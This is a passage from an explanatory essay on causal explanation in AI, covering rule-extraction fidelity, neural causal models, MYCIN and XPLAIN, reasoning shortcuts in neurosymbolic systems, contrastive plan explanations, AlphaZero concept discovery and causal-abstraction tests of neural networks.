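According to the rules, B would have won only below 54 dB, but the true threshold, as before, is about 56.7 dB. Garcez says that extracted descriptions hold "up to fidelity error", and here that error makes the counterfactual threshold wrong, even though the rules correctly explain the actual choice.

Fidelity can also be high when the explanation is wrong. Suppose that in the shop's stock the energy rating tracks noise exactly, so that a machine 4 dB quieter always has a rating 0.1 higher. The engineer could replace "at least 4 dB quieter" in Rule 1 with "at least 0.1 better in energy rating". On the shop's stock, the new rules would give the same outputs as before and so have the same fidelity, but the new trace would cite the energy rating, which the network does not use. To expose the error, the engineer has to test pairs in which the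 rating changes and the noise does not. Fidelity supports a causal claim only if the test cases include such interventions.

Garcez and Lamb complain that many popular methods do not measure fidelity at all. They report that the fidelity of LIME, a widely used tool that explains one prediction at a time, can be very low. Such an explanation may look excellent without explaining the system in question. They would prefer an extraction method with a proof that its rules converge on the network's behaviour, but the computation such methods need usually grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

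Size is the greater obstacle. Garcez calls extraction from large language models "a daunting task, if not impossible". He would rather extract knowledge from small parts of a network during training, reason about it, put the result back and continue training. Even with modular extraction, Garcez and Lamb report, the loss of accuracy could compound when researchers extracted rules layer by layer from one kind of deep network. Extracting a rule set is therefore still mostly a hope for the systems that most people now use.

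### Which parts of a causal model must be symbolic

The variables and equations of a structural causal model also define a graph that shows which variables depend on which. The equations in the washing machine example were short enough to write down, but the definition doesn't require that. In *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), Kevin Xia and colleagues define neural causal models, which replace each equation with a neural network. Each network computes one variable from the variables that variable depends on and a random input for everything the model leaves out.

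In a neural version of the shop's model, the named variables would still be the noise, price and energy rating of each machine, the two scores and the choice. One network would compute each score and another would compute the choice. An engineer could find out what would have happened if B's noise had been 50 dB by setting that variable to 50 and running the networks again. The answer may be exactly right even though "noise: −3" appears nowhere in the model.

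Xia and colleagues prove that for any structural causal model whose variables have finitely many values, some neural causal model gives the same answers at all three of Pearl's levels. But a neural causal model that fits the observed data may still be wrong about interventions. The researchers therefore supply the causal graph as a symbolic constraint, which limits the causal relationships the learned part of the model can use to fit the data. Even then, some questions have no unique answer.

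Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) give a similar picture in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*. RAIL stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, and Garcez and Lamb are among the 17 authors. They describe causal modelling as a pattern in which a symbolic structure, typically a graph, mediates between learning from data and formal reasoning. They rank representations from a network's hidden numbers to formal logic, and place causal models in between as a mixed form.

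Premise 3 is therefore too strong. A causal model needs variables that someone can set individually and a record of what depends on what, but it does not need symbolic rules for those dependences. A defender of the symbolic view can fairly reply that the variables and the graph are symbols, and that no one could pose the what-if question without them. But this is a much smaller role for symbols than Marcus or the blog post had in mind. It also leaves open whether the system itself has to work with those symbols. Silver and Mitchell, for instance, think in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI* that symbols characterise the processes that make up thought and are not its building blocks.

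### What MYCIN could not explain

If symbols were enough for causal knowledge, the rule-based programs of the 1970s should have been good at explaining. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) note that early systems such as MYCIN let people trace a chain of inferences, but were brittle and hard to extend to complex, noisy situations. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. A doctor could ask why it had requested a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would list rules in response.

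William Clancey found the limits of this when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His example in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) is a rule about the antibiotic tetracycline: if the patient is less than eight years old, do not prescribe it. He set out the reasoning behind the rule as a chain:

tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds in growing bones → the teeth discolour → an undesirable change in the body → do not give tetracycline

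MYCIN contained only the first and last links, joined in a single rule. It could report that it had applied the rule because the patient was six, but it could not explain to a student what a patient's age has to do with antibiotics. A doctor who knows the missing links can see that discoloured teeth may be acceptable if no other drug will save the child's life, but someone who knows only the rule has no basis for making that exception.

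When asked why it had recommended another drug rather than tetracycline, MYCIN could cite the patient's age. That was a true causal explanation of its choice, because the rule would not have applied to a nine-year-old. But it covered only the system's causes, not the world's, because MYCIN had no representation of why tetracycline harms children. Its symbols were enough to explain what the program did, but not why a program ought to do it.

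William Swartout responded by keeping the reasons that programmers normally leave out. For his system XPLAIN, also published in 1983, he wrote down causal facts about the heart drug digitalis separately from general principles of treatment. An automatic programmer then combined the two to produce the advice program and recorded each step. When a doctor asked why the program requested a patient's blood calcium level, XPLAIN could use this record to explain that raised calcium makes the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, that digitalis does the same, and that the program therefore lowers the dose when calcium is high.

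XPLAIN was as symbolic as MYCIN, so its success doesn't count against the symbolic view. It differed from MYCIN because people had given it causal knowledge and it kept track of how it used that knowledge. Neurosymbolic researchers still treat adding causal knowledge as a separate task. *Causal Neurosymbolic AI*, by Jaimini, Henson and Sheth, proposes adding explicit representations of causality to neurosymbolic systems, which would be unnecessary if rules and logic already represented causality.

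### Right answers from wrongly learned concepts

Few people now want to build a complete AI system from handwritten rules. In the usual hybrid design, a network turns raw input such as a camera image into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons with them. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that the proof trace accurately reports the symbolic reasoning, but someone has to study the network separately to learn how it produced the symbols.

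How much this matters depends on the question. Nirenburg and colleagues demonstrate a simulated drone and ground vehicle that search a flat for a man's lost keys. When the vehicle asks what the keys look like, on-screen panels show why. Its plan for finding a lost object requires the object's type, its features and where someone last saw it, and so far the vehicle has only the type. This answers "why ask rather than search?" well. The panels do not cover what the system does through machine learning, such as how the robots move or search a space. The researchers say nobody needs to hear how a robot keeps its balance, but the owner of the keys might well ask why the vehicle searched a room in one order rather than another.

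Some hybrids leave the choice itself unexplained. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. As Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge, AlphaProof can't explain why it proposes a particular lemma, an intermediate result on the way to a proof. The finished proof explains why the theorem is true, but not why the system tried this lemma rather than another, because a network made that choice.

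More troubling, the network may produce symbols that do not mean what their names suggest. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call this a reasoning shortcut. Their example is a self-driving car whose rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. During training, the car receives feedback only on whether it should have stopped, and its network must learn from that alone when to switch on the symbols "pedestrian" and "red_light".

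Both symbols have the same consequence, so the network can confuse them without losing accuracy. It may learn to switch on "red_light" whenever it detects either a red light or a pedestrian. The car then stops whenever it should, but when it stops for a woman crossing the road, its explanation is a red light that is not there. The mistake becomes dangerous if engineers later add a rule that in an emergency the car may proceed when no pedestrian is on the road. In an emergency, the car would then drive on while the woman is still crossing, because "pedestrian" is switched off.

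The false explanation passes the causal test, because the symbol "red_light" did make the car stop, and the car would have gone if the symbol had been off. Every step in the proof trace correctly records what the program did. But the symbol does not correspond to the thing in the street that a listener takes it to name. A trace made of words is especially misleading because people assume they know what "red_light" means, while they would never guess the meaning of neuron 4,017. Marconato and colleagues point out that programmers are used to choosing a symbol's name and having it mean what they chose.

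Designers also can't rely on stricter rules to remove the ambiguity. Marra and colleagues describe a network that sees three handwritten digits and learns only that the first two must add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by labelling every image 0. The direct remedy is to train the network on examples in which people have labelled the intermediate concepts as well as the final answer, but labelling is expensive. Marconato and colleagues review cheaper remedies, such as training on several tasks at once, and conclude that preventing shortcuts without much labelling remains an open problem.

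Reasoning shortcuts weaken the contrast the symbolic argument relies on. The complaint about networks was that no one can tell what their numbers stand for. When a hybrid system learns its own symbols, someone still has to find out what those symbols stand for, by changing what the camera sees and checking which symbols change.

### Too many rules to read

Even correct symbols don't help much if there are millions of them. Garcez and Lamb concede that a large knowledge base may be no more explainable than a large neural network. They mention random forests, which combine many decision trees. Each tree is a readable set of logical conditions, but the whole forest is notoriously hard to interpret.

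They reply that people usually ask about one case, and can follow the few rules that led to its outcome without reading the whole rule base. This is a good answer for many questions, including the one about the washing machines. It works less well when the foil needs its own explanation, because a trace records how the system reached A and contains nothing about B. If a program chooses one drug from fifty, it may not have chosen another because a rule failed to apply, and there may be many ways it could have chosen that other drug. To answer the question, someone has to use the rules to construct a comparison of the two cases.

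Marra and colleagues are more guarded than Garcez and Lamb. They regard neurosymbolic systems as typically interpretable by design if the symbolic reasoning has bounded complexity and the network and the rules attach the same meanings to the symbols. They also reject the claim that neurosymbolic methods cannot scale, which they see as a misconception. They agree that exact calculation can take too much computation, but approximate methods have handled proteins in which several thousand amino acids interact. This answers a doubt about computing power but doesn't help a person who has to read the result. The same researchers note that logic solvers can reason over millions of variables, which no human could do.

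Another common misconception, more relevant to explanation, is that the symbolic part of a hybrid must be differentiable. This roughly means that small changes in its inputs must produce smooth changes in its output, so that the usual training method can work through it. Marra and colleagues describe several ways to train the network without this. Designers can therefore keep the rules as ordinary logic instead of building them into the training objective, and people can inspect the reasoning each time the system runs.

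In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Yang (2026) proposes that language models pass through a limited number of symbolic checkpoints before producing an output. People must be able to understand each checkpoint without a separate analysis tool, and changing its value must change the later computation. The network can remain opaque between checkpoints. In Yang's example, a company's system handles a refund request, and an auditor can inspect and correct the amount before the system pays it.

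Yang argues that weaker and stronger requirements both fail. If a model becomes readable only after it has produced its output, an audit comes too late to prevent harm, and one checkpoint isn't enough to locate an error in a computation with many steps. Making the whole network readable would require a separate dimension for each concept. This would waste capacity, because a network can store far more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly.

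In the washing machine example, a checkpoint might display the noise level that the system has registered for each model. If a database error had made B's figure wrong, an employee could correct it and see the recommendation switch to B. This would give the customer a causal explanation from a single symbol, without extracted rules or an account of the network before or after the checkpoint.

In the paper, Yang argues for such systems but reports no experiments. Existing examples mostly use small networks on narrow tasks. A general-purpose assistant would need a symbolic vocabulary as broad as its subject matter, and Yang cites Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s, as evidence that experts cannot write one by hand. Reasoning shortcuts can also affect checkpoints, because a network still fills in their values. An employee can compare a refund amount with the receipt, but would find it much harder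 to verify a checkpoint labelled "customer acted in good faith", even though it is just as easy to read.

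## Symbols for talking to people, not for thinking

Yang's checkpoints would change how a network computes, whereas Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) would leave the computation unchanged. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, they leave open whether AI systems need symbols for their own reasoning, but argue that a system working with people needs a symbolic interface, a layer of human-understandable concepts through which it takes advice and gives explanations. On this view, a network could choose washing machines without containing anything like the scoring rule, as long as it could correctly tell the customer that B is too loud.

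Their argument for shared symbols is that the alternatives are worse. Without them, people would have to learn to read the machine's internal representations, or both sides would have to exchange raw data such as images, videos and recordings of movement. Kambhampati and colleagues call the first option a poor way for us to design our own future. They think the second takes too much mental effort once a task involves a series of decisions and explicit rules, and they suspect that humans developed language to avoid that effort.

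A car stuck behind a truck could show its passenger the camera image with the truck highlighted, but the truck would be highlighted whether the car was waiting for it to move or for a chance to overtake. Advice is also awkward to give in pictures. A passenger who never wants to overtake near a school could compare pairs of recorded drives until the system worked out the rule, or could simply state it. Kambhampati and colleagues would keep pictures and demonstrations, and object only to relying on them alone. In EXPAND, a system from the same group, a person training a game-playing network names the objects that matter to a move, and an object detector turns the names into regions of the image, so the network still works with pixels.

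A system might also invent symbols. Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that these would help, because a system forms abstractions to make its computation efficient, and there is no reason for these to match the ones people use. A recommendation system might have a single token for machines that are both loud and narrow, but that symbol would mean nothing to a customer. The interface therefore needs concepts that people already have.

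If this is right, the symbolic argument rests on confusing what listeners need with what reasoning requires. People need symbols to understand a causal explanation, but a system can make good choices without them, and those choices still have causes.

### How a system can answer "why not B?"

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) turned the proposal into a working method. It illustrates the method with a modified version of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must get past a skull to reach a key. The system plans to jump over the skull, at a total cost of 20. A user asks why it does not walk left through the skull, or attack the skull and then walk on. These two alternatives are the foils.

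The system has a model of the game that the user cannot read, perhaps a neural network or a simulator. The method requires only that the system can use this model to try an action in a given state and find the action's result and cost. The user supplies concepts such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", with examples of game states where each does and does not apply. The system trains a classifier to recognise each concept, then runs the foil (the alternative the user proposed) in its model to see whether it fails or succeeds at a higher cost.

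Walking left into the skull fails. To find out why, the system takes random steps from states along the plan and the foil to sample similar situations. Its candidate preconditions are all the concepts that were absent when the action failed, including negative ones such as "no skull on the left". If walking left works in some sampled state where the player does not hold the key, the system rules out holding the key as a precondition. "No skull on the left" remains, so the system explains that walking left failed because it requires that there be no skull on the left.

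Attacking the skull works but costs more than the system's own plan. For each step of the foil, the system picks a concept that was present and finds the action's lowest cost in any sampled state with that concept. It adds up these minimum costs until they exceed the cost of its own plan, and it tries combinations of concepts only if single ones are not enough. Here the system explains that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

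If the system rules out every candidate, or finds no combination of concepts that makes the foil's cost high enough, it signals that the vocabulary is incomplete. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that it could then highlight part of the screen and ask the user for a concept that applies there.

The system also calculates how confident it is in each answer. A true precondition must be present whenever the action works, whereas any other concept will be present only as often as it usually is. Suppose a concept is present in a proportion p of all states, the classifiers make no mistakes, the samples are independent and the system starts from even odds. After n sampled states in which the action worked and the concept was present, the probability that it is a precondition is:

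1 / (1 + pⁿ)

Two samples are enough to reach a probability of 99% for a concept present in 10% of states, but 100 samples reach only about 52% for one present in 99.9% of states. "No skull on the left" is nearly always true, so the system cannot be very confident even when it is right. The full calculation also accounts for classifier errors.

### What the tests found

Sreedharan and colleagues tried the method on four failed foils in Montezuma's Revenge and on variants of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one variant, the player had to turn on a switch before pushing the box. In others, pushing cost 10 instead of 1 while the switch was off or when the player stood on certain pink cells. They chose the concepts for Montezuma's Revenge themselves, but for Sokoban they asked 13 graduate students to play and describe what seemed relevant.

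The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on average, and the search found the correct precondition or cost in every case. The system's average confidence was above 0.99 for the Sokoban costs but only about 0.5 for three of the four Montezuma foils. The researchers could check the answers because they knew the rules of these games, but nobody knows the equivalent rules for most systems that people want explained.

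They then asked students which explanations they found more useful. Of 20 students, 19 preferred an explanation naming the missing precondition to one that only showed which action had failed. For costs, 16 out of 20 preferred the concept-based explanation according to the paper's main results, but only 14 according to an appendix. The difference matters because 14 falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. If students had no preference, 14 or more would choose that explanation about 6% of the time. Students rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at about 3.5 out of 5 for preconditions and 3.2 for costs.

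Another experiment compared concept-based explanations with saliency maps, which highlight regions of an image. Students played the Sokoban variant with the switch, and each time they tried something impossible, they saw an explanation and had to start again. The 23 who received concept-based explanations finished in 44 seconds and 36 steps on average, while the 25 who received saliency maps took 134 seconds and 53 steps. Every saliency map highlighted the switch, which was the right region, but did not show players what to do with it.

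This is good evidence that words can teach a rule faster than highlighting can, but weaker evidence about explaining an AI's choices, because the explanations concerned the students' own failed moves. Telling students that pushing requires the switch to be on also comes close to telling them the solution.

### Correcting the listener's picture

*Bridging the Gap* assumes the user knows nothing about how the system's actions work. But people who ask "why not B?" usually have some picture of the system, and they ask because that picture is partly wrong. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) treat an explanation as a correction to the user's picture. They criticize earlier planning programs for explaining plans only in terms of the program's own model, a "soliloquy" that helps an expert debugging the program but few other people.

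One example is a mobile robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may fall over. To deliver a block, it picks the block up, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. Someone who does not know about the risk expects it to skip the tucking. The person's model leaves out three facts that are in the robot's: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The robot needs to mention only that moving requires a tucked arm, because that correction is enough to make its plan the best one in the person's model too.

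Chakraborti and colleagues call the smallest set of corrections that achieves this a minimally complete explanation. Their algorithm searches through possible corrections, each of which must bring the person's model closer to the robot's, so it cannot choose a falsehood that happens to make the plan look good. But a short explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Suppose they discover that moving requires a lowered torso, but still do not know that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan now seems to be missing a step. The robot could have prevented this by explaining both effects of tucking at the start, but that explanation would have been longer.

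This approach, called model reconciliation, helps decide between the two true answers in the washing machine example. A customer who thought both machines were equally loud needs to know B's noise level. A customer who knew the noise levels but assumed the system ranked machines by price needs to hear about the weights.

Finding out what the person believes is difficult. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the system already has the person's model, in the same planning language as its own, and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. In practice, a robot would have to learn the model from the person's behaviour. Even with a perfect model, there may be several smallest corrections, and a survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), reports that people value equivalent corrections differently. *Contrastive Explanations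 of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead turns the user's question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. Someone who asks why the robot did not move straight away can then compare its plan with what happens under that constraint. With this method, the system does not have to work out everything the user believes.

### When an approximation misleads

An explanation in the user's words only approximates the system's model. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that because users supply the concepts, the method could easily produce explanations that confirm what users already believed. The system therefore withholds any explanation whose confidence falls below a threshold. This helps with unreliable classifiers and small samples, but it offers less protection when the real cause is missing from the vocabulary.

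Suppose the car behind the truck can overtake only when its sensors have a long enough view of the road. The passenger has supplied the concept "low vehicle ahead", but none for the sensors' view. If the view was long enough in the sampled situations only when the vehicle in front was low, the search will accept "low vehicle ahead" as a precondition, with high confidence if low vehicles are rare. The system then tells the passenger that the car cannot overtake tall vehicles, which is false on a bend where the sensors have a clear view past them. The system has found a concept that fits, so it doesn't signal that its vocabulary is incomplete.

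Discovering the mistake requires varying the vehicle's height and the view of the road separately, just as the engineer had to separate noise from energy ratings. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a similar danger when a system interprets what people do, and recommend that it always keep some uncertainty about its hypotheses. Concepts often overlap in practice. Many of the students' Sokoban concepts were correlated, and some described the same thing, but confidence was calculated in the experiments as if all the concepts were independent.

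A true answer can also leave out something important. The method names only one missing precondition, because people prefer short explanations. If overtaking requires a clear lane and a dry road, but the lane is occupied and the road is icy, clearing the lane would not have let the car overtake. The occupied lane therefore fails the simple counterfactual test, like the rain that soaked the walker. Even if overtaking had been possible, the car might still have chosen to wait.

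A more basic limitation is that the method explains what the system's model implies about A and B. This explains the choice only if the system chose by reasoning soundly from that model, which Sreedharan and colleagues assume. Suppose a network had learned to jump whenever a skull appeared, without comparing the costs of jumping and attacking. The method would still give the user the same explanation about cost, which would be correct about the game but wrong about how the network chose.

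Sreedharan and colleagues concede that in such a case people could trust the system more than it deserves, and that someone would need to test separately whether its behaviour follows its model. They also think the method could be useful as a "preference account", the kind of case for A over B that Miller calls a justification. It could help a person and a machine find a better plan together, however the machine arrived at A.

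### Concepts for which people have no word

A system that outperforms people may rely on concepts that nobody has named. Kambhampati and colleagues accept this, and suggest that such a system would have to teach its concepts to people, as tutoring software does. The best test so far comes from chess. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its network. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that humans did not have.

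They started from contrasts between moves. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of a game before it chooses one. Schut and colleagues compared the network's internal activity along the chosen continuation with its activity along worse ones. They represented a concept as a vector v, a list of numbers with one entry for each unit in a layer of the network. For a concept that the plan is meant to promote, they required that

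v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the activity along the chosen continuation and z⁻ is the activity along a worse one. The products measure how strongly the concept is present. Many vectors may satisfy the condition, so they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero.

This produced many candidates, most of them useless or familiar. To find useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the finished program in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and checked whether it chose better moves in others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then tested the rest for novelty by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct a vector more accurately than patterns from human games, which eliminated 27.1% of them.

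Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. They first tried chess puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
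|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Across the 13 concepts, results improved for eight, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The study was small, and no comparison group studied unrelated positions. Some of the improvement may have come from easier puzzles in the last round, or from learning to expect counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept.

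One puzzle suggests that a missing word is less of an obstacle than it seems. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. If the pawn had stayed where it was, the same sacrifice would have lost. This explains, in terms any chess player knows, why AlphaZero's move was better.

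The idea that connects this puzzle with the others for the same concept has no name. Schut and colleagues describe it, but admit that their description may not capture the concept fully and that the common element is not obvious. People can therefore understand a single choice without a word for the general idea behind it, but they would need that idea to predict what the system will do next. The grandmasters seem to have learned some of it from examples alone, so communication without words is possible, though here it took world-class players and long analysis.

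The study leaves open whether AlphaZero chose its moves because of these concepts. The vectors capture an association, namely how the continuations it chose differ from those it rejected. Teaching the concepts to someone else does not show that changing the network's activity along a vector would change its move.

### What language models add

Collecting a vocabulary was a large part of the work in 2021, when Kambhampati and colleagues discussed asking users for concepts, extracting them from documents and building shared databases for particular fields. Fluent language models make much of this easier. They can accept a question in ordinary words, ask for the foil when the user leaves it out, and adapt an answer for a customer or a developer. They can also ask what the user expected, which provides some of the information that model reconciliation methods previously assumed.

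Language models therefore supply the words of a symbolic interface, but someone still has to connect those words to the system. Suppose the shop adds a language model to its website to explain the recommendations. If the model is given only the product descriptions, it may well give the false answer about energy. To answer correctly, it needs to run the recommendation system with B's noise or energy rating changed and base its answer on the results. An engineer could then check each explanation against those tests. If the language model itself made the recommendation, an engineer could still rerun it with altered inputs, but would need separate evidence to tell whether its stated reasons were true.

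The words must also mean the same to the user as they do in the tests. Kambhampati and colleagues think data from the general public is enough for everyday concepts, but specialised fields may need examples from the people who use the terms. For example, a language model may use "quiet" correctly in conversation while the recommendation system applies a threshold of 60 dB, even though a customer who sleeps next to the machine would not call 60 dB quiet.

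Fluency also makes a missing concept harder to notice. The search in *Bridging the Gap* can stop and signal that none of the user's concepts explains why B fails. A language model has a word for almost everything, so unless its designers build in a similar test, it can always offer the passenger a plausible reason for staying behind the truck.

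## Finding a causal account inside a learned network

The reason a car gives for staying behind the truck can sound right and still be false, so checking it takes evidence about how the car's software works. Some researchers believe they can get this evidence even from a network that nobody designed to contain symbols. They write down a simple causal model of how the network might reach its decisions, change the network's internal state, and check whether its outputs change as the model predicts. If the predictions hold across many changes, they conclude that the network's learned representations implement the model.

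The approach belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Atticus Geiger and colleagues are optimistic about it because researchers can measure and change each number in a neural network exactly. Few other sciences have this advantage, since nobody can set every variable in the weather, a brain or an economy. Geiger and colleagues therefore think researchers can put claims about the structure of networks to the strictest experimental tests.

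That precision applies to the numbers but not yet to concepts such as B's noise. Causal abstraction is a way to test a claim about which numbers represent which concept.

### One system, two descriptions

A physicist can describe a gas by the movements of its molecules or, at a higher level, by its temperature and pressure (Lorenz and Tull, 2026, *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*). Causal abstraction is a relation in which a simple causal model predicts what interventions on a detailed system will do. In interpretability research, the detailed, low-level model L is the network itself, with a variable for the activity of each unit. The high-level model H has a few variables that people can name.

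Two maps connect the models. The state map τ converts a state of the network into values of the high-level variables. The intervention map ω converts an intervention on those variables into a matching change inside the network. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every input x and every intervention i under consideration:

τ(L(x, ω(i))) = H(x, i)

On the left, a researcher makes the change inside the network, runs the network and translates the result into high-level terms. On the right, the researcher makes the intervention in the simple model. The two results must match. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, states the condition in this form but requires only approximate equality. Even this approximate version is more demanding than fidelity, which compares outputs on ordinary inputs regardless of how the network produced them.

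The idea began outside neural network research. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) traces it to a 2017 proposal by Rubenstein and colleagues that the probabilities of the high-level results should match those of the translated low-level results after every intervention. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern objected in 2019 that a convenient choice of probabilities could hide real differences between the two mechanisms. They asked for maps that work for any probabilities of the low-level exogenous values.

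Beckers and Halpern also defined a stricter relation called constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has a separate group of low-level variables. This matters because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains, perfect agreement between two models under interventions may not show where the low-level model represents each high-level variable.

Geiger and colleagues began applying these ideas to neural networks in 2021. They soon had to relax the requirement that each high-level variable have its own group of units, because networks often spread one concept over many units and use one unit for several concepts. Their later work uses a reversible function, called an alignment map, to re-express a layer's activity in new coordinates, and then assigns each high-level variable its own coordinates.

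### Swapping the noise between two pairs of machines

Suppose that one layer of the washing-machine network, which learned to choose as the scoring rule does, has only two units, with activities h₁ and h₂. An engineer suspects that the network computes A's lead by adding the contributions of noise (n) and price (p). For the two machines in the shop, n is +1.5 and p is −0.5, so A leads by 1.0.

Neither unit holds n or p by itself. Each one mixes them:

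h₁ = 0.6n + 0.8p

h₂ = 0.8n − 0.6p

The engineer needs an alignment map that undoes the mixture:

n = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂

p = 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂

The test is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the value that part had on another input. The engineer chooses a second pair, in which A makes 60 dB and costs 400 while B makes 56 dB and costs 800. Noise now counts against A by 0.3 and price counts in its favour by 0.5, so the network picks A again, by 0.2.

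The engineer then reruns the network on the original pair, but replaces the noise value with the −0.3 from the second pair and leaves the price value unchanged. The engineer converts both values back into h₁ and h₂ and runs the rest of the network. The simple model predicts a lead of −0.3 − 0.5 = −0.8, so the choice should flip to B.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Noise (n) | Price (p) | A's lead | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
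| Original pair | 0.50 | 1.50 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | A |
| Second pair | 0.22 | −0.54 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 | A |
| Original pair with the second pair's noise | −0.58 | 0.06 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 | B |

Neither pair produces B when unaltered, so if the network does choose B, the engineer cannot have simply copied the second pair's choice into the first. The engineer also needed the alignment map, because swapping one unit at a time would not have flipped the choice. Copying h₁ alone would have left A ahead by about 0.61, and copying h₂ alone by about 0.59.

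The test can also expose an explanation that names the right cause but is wrong about how it led to the choice. In the earlier example, a software fault prints the first machine on the list whenever a noise figure reaches 70 dB. B's 70 dB would trigger the fault before the engineer's change could have any effect, so the output would stay at A and the prediction would fail.

Swaps can even distinguish between accounts that make identical predictions about every pair of machines. A system could work out A's lead attribute by attribute, as here, or compute a total score for each machine and compare the totals. Both methods always pick the same winner. But if both machines become 10 dB louder, both scores fall by 0.75, while n, p, h₁ and h₂ stay the same. This layer therefore does not encode the two scores, and an engineer could not swap A's score between runs there.

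One successful swap is weak evidence, because a wrong account will sometimes predict the output correctly. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction. The technique is a form of activation patching in which researchers use a simple model to predict the effect of each patch in advance.

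### A search through a language model

An engineer can't normally write down how a network mixes its variables, so Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to find this alignment map automatically. The researcher proposes a high-level model and chooses how many coordinates to assign to each of its variables. A training procedure then performs many swaps, adjusting the map after each batch to bring the network's outputs closer to the high-level model's predictions. The researcher measures accuracy on swaps not used in training.

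Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ran this search on Pythia, a family of language models made for studying how models develop during training. The models had to complete sentences about two people. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right completion is "Juana". The proposed high-level model records in a single intermediate variable whether the giver was named first or second, then answers with the other name. Copying that variable from a sentence with the opposite order should make the language model name the wrong person.

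The results for linear maps were encouraging. Like the one in the shop, the linear maps used here turn or mirror the coordinates without bending or stretching them. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to master the task at about training step 3,000. The accuracy of the swaps followed a similar course, and came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained. One would expect this pattern if the network had gradually learned the proposed algorithm.

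However, the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. Sutter and colleagues observe that in these cases the map may have learned part of the task. If so, part of its score reflects the investigator's tool and not the network.

### A flexible map can fit almost anything

This suspicion becomes much more serious when the map can bend the coordinates in any way. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, for any algorithm for a task and any network that solves the task, some reversible map matches the two with perfect accuracy on every swap.

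The first assumption is that the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can. The second is that each layer keeps enough information to tell every input from every other. They prove that, ignoring rounding, this almost surely holds before training for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. For each possible output, every layer must also have some state that produces it. The network must have enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, and it must solve the task.

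Informally, these conditions suffice because, if a layer's state identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recognise the input and look up the value the algorithm's variable would have had. After a swap, the map can convert the result into whichever state makes the network output what the algorithm predicts. A network that had merely memorised the best choice for every pair in the shop would then appear to add up noise and price, when the map would be doing all the adding.

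The experiments went further than the proof by including networks that could not do the task. With flexible maps, the search reached 100% accuracy on untrained Pythia models with random weights. It also found close matches in the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never mastered the task. On a simpler problem, checking whether two pairs each contain equal inputs or each contain unequal inputs, the search reached more than 80% accuracy on random networks.

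In practice, the search did not always succeed. On the same problem, a third algorithm, which copies the first input before using it, stayed at around 50% for every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even their flexible map was too small for this algorithm, because the layers do seem to contain that input.

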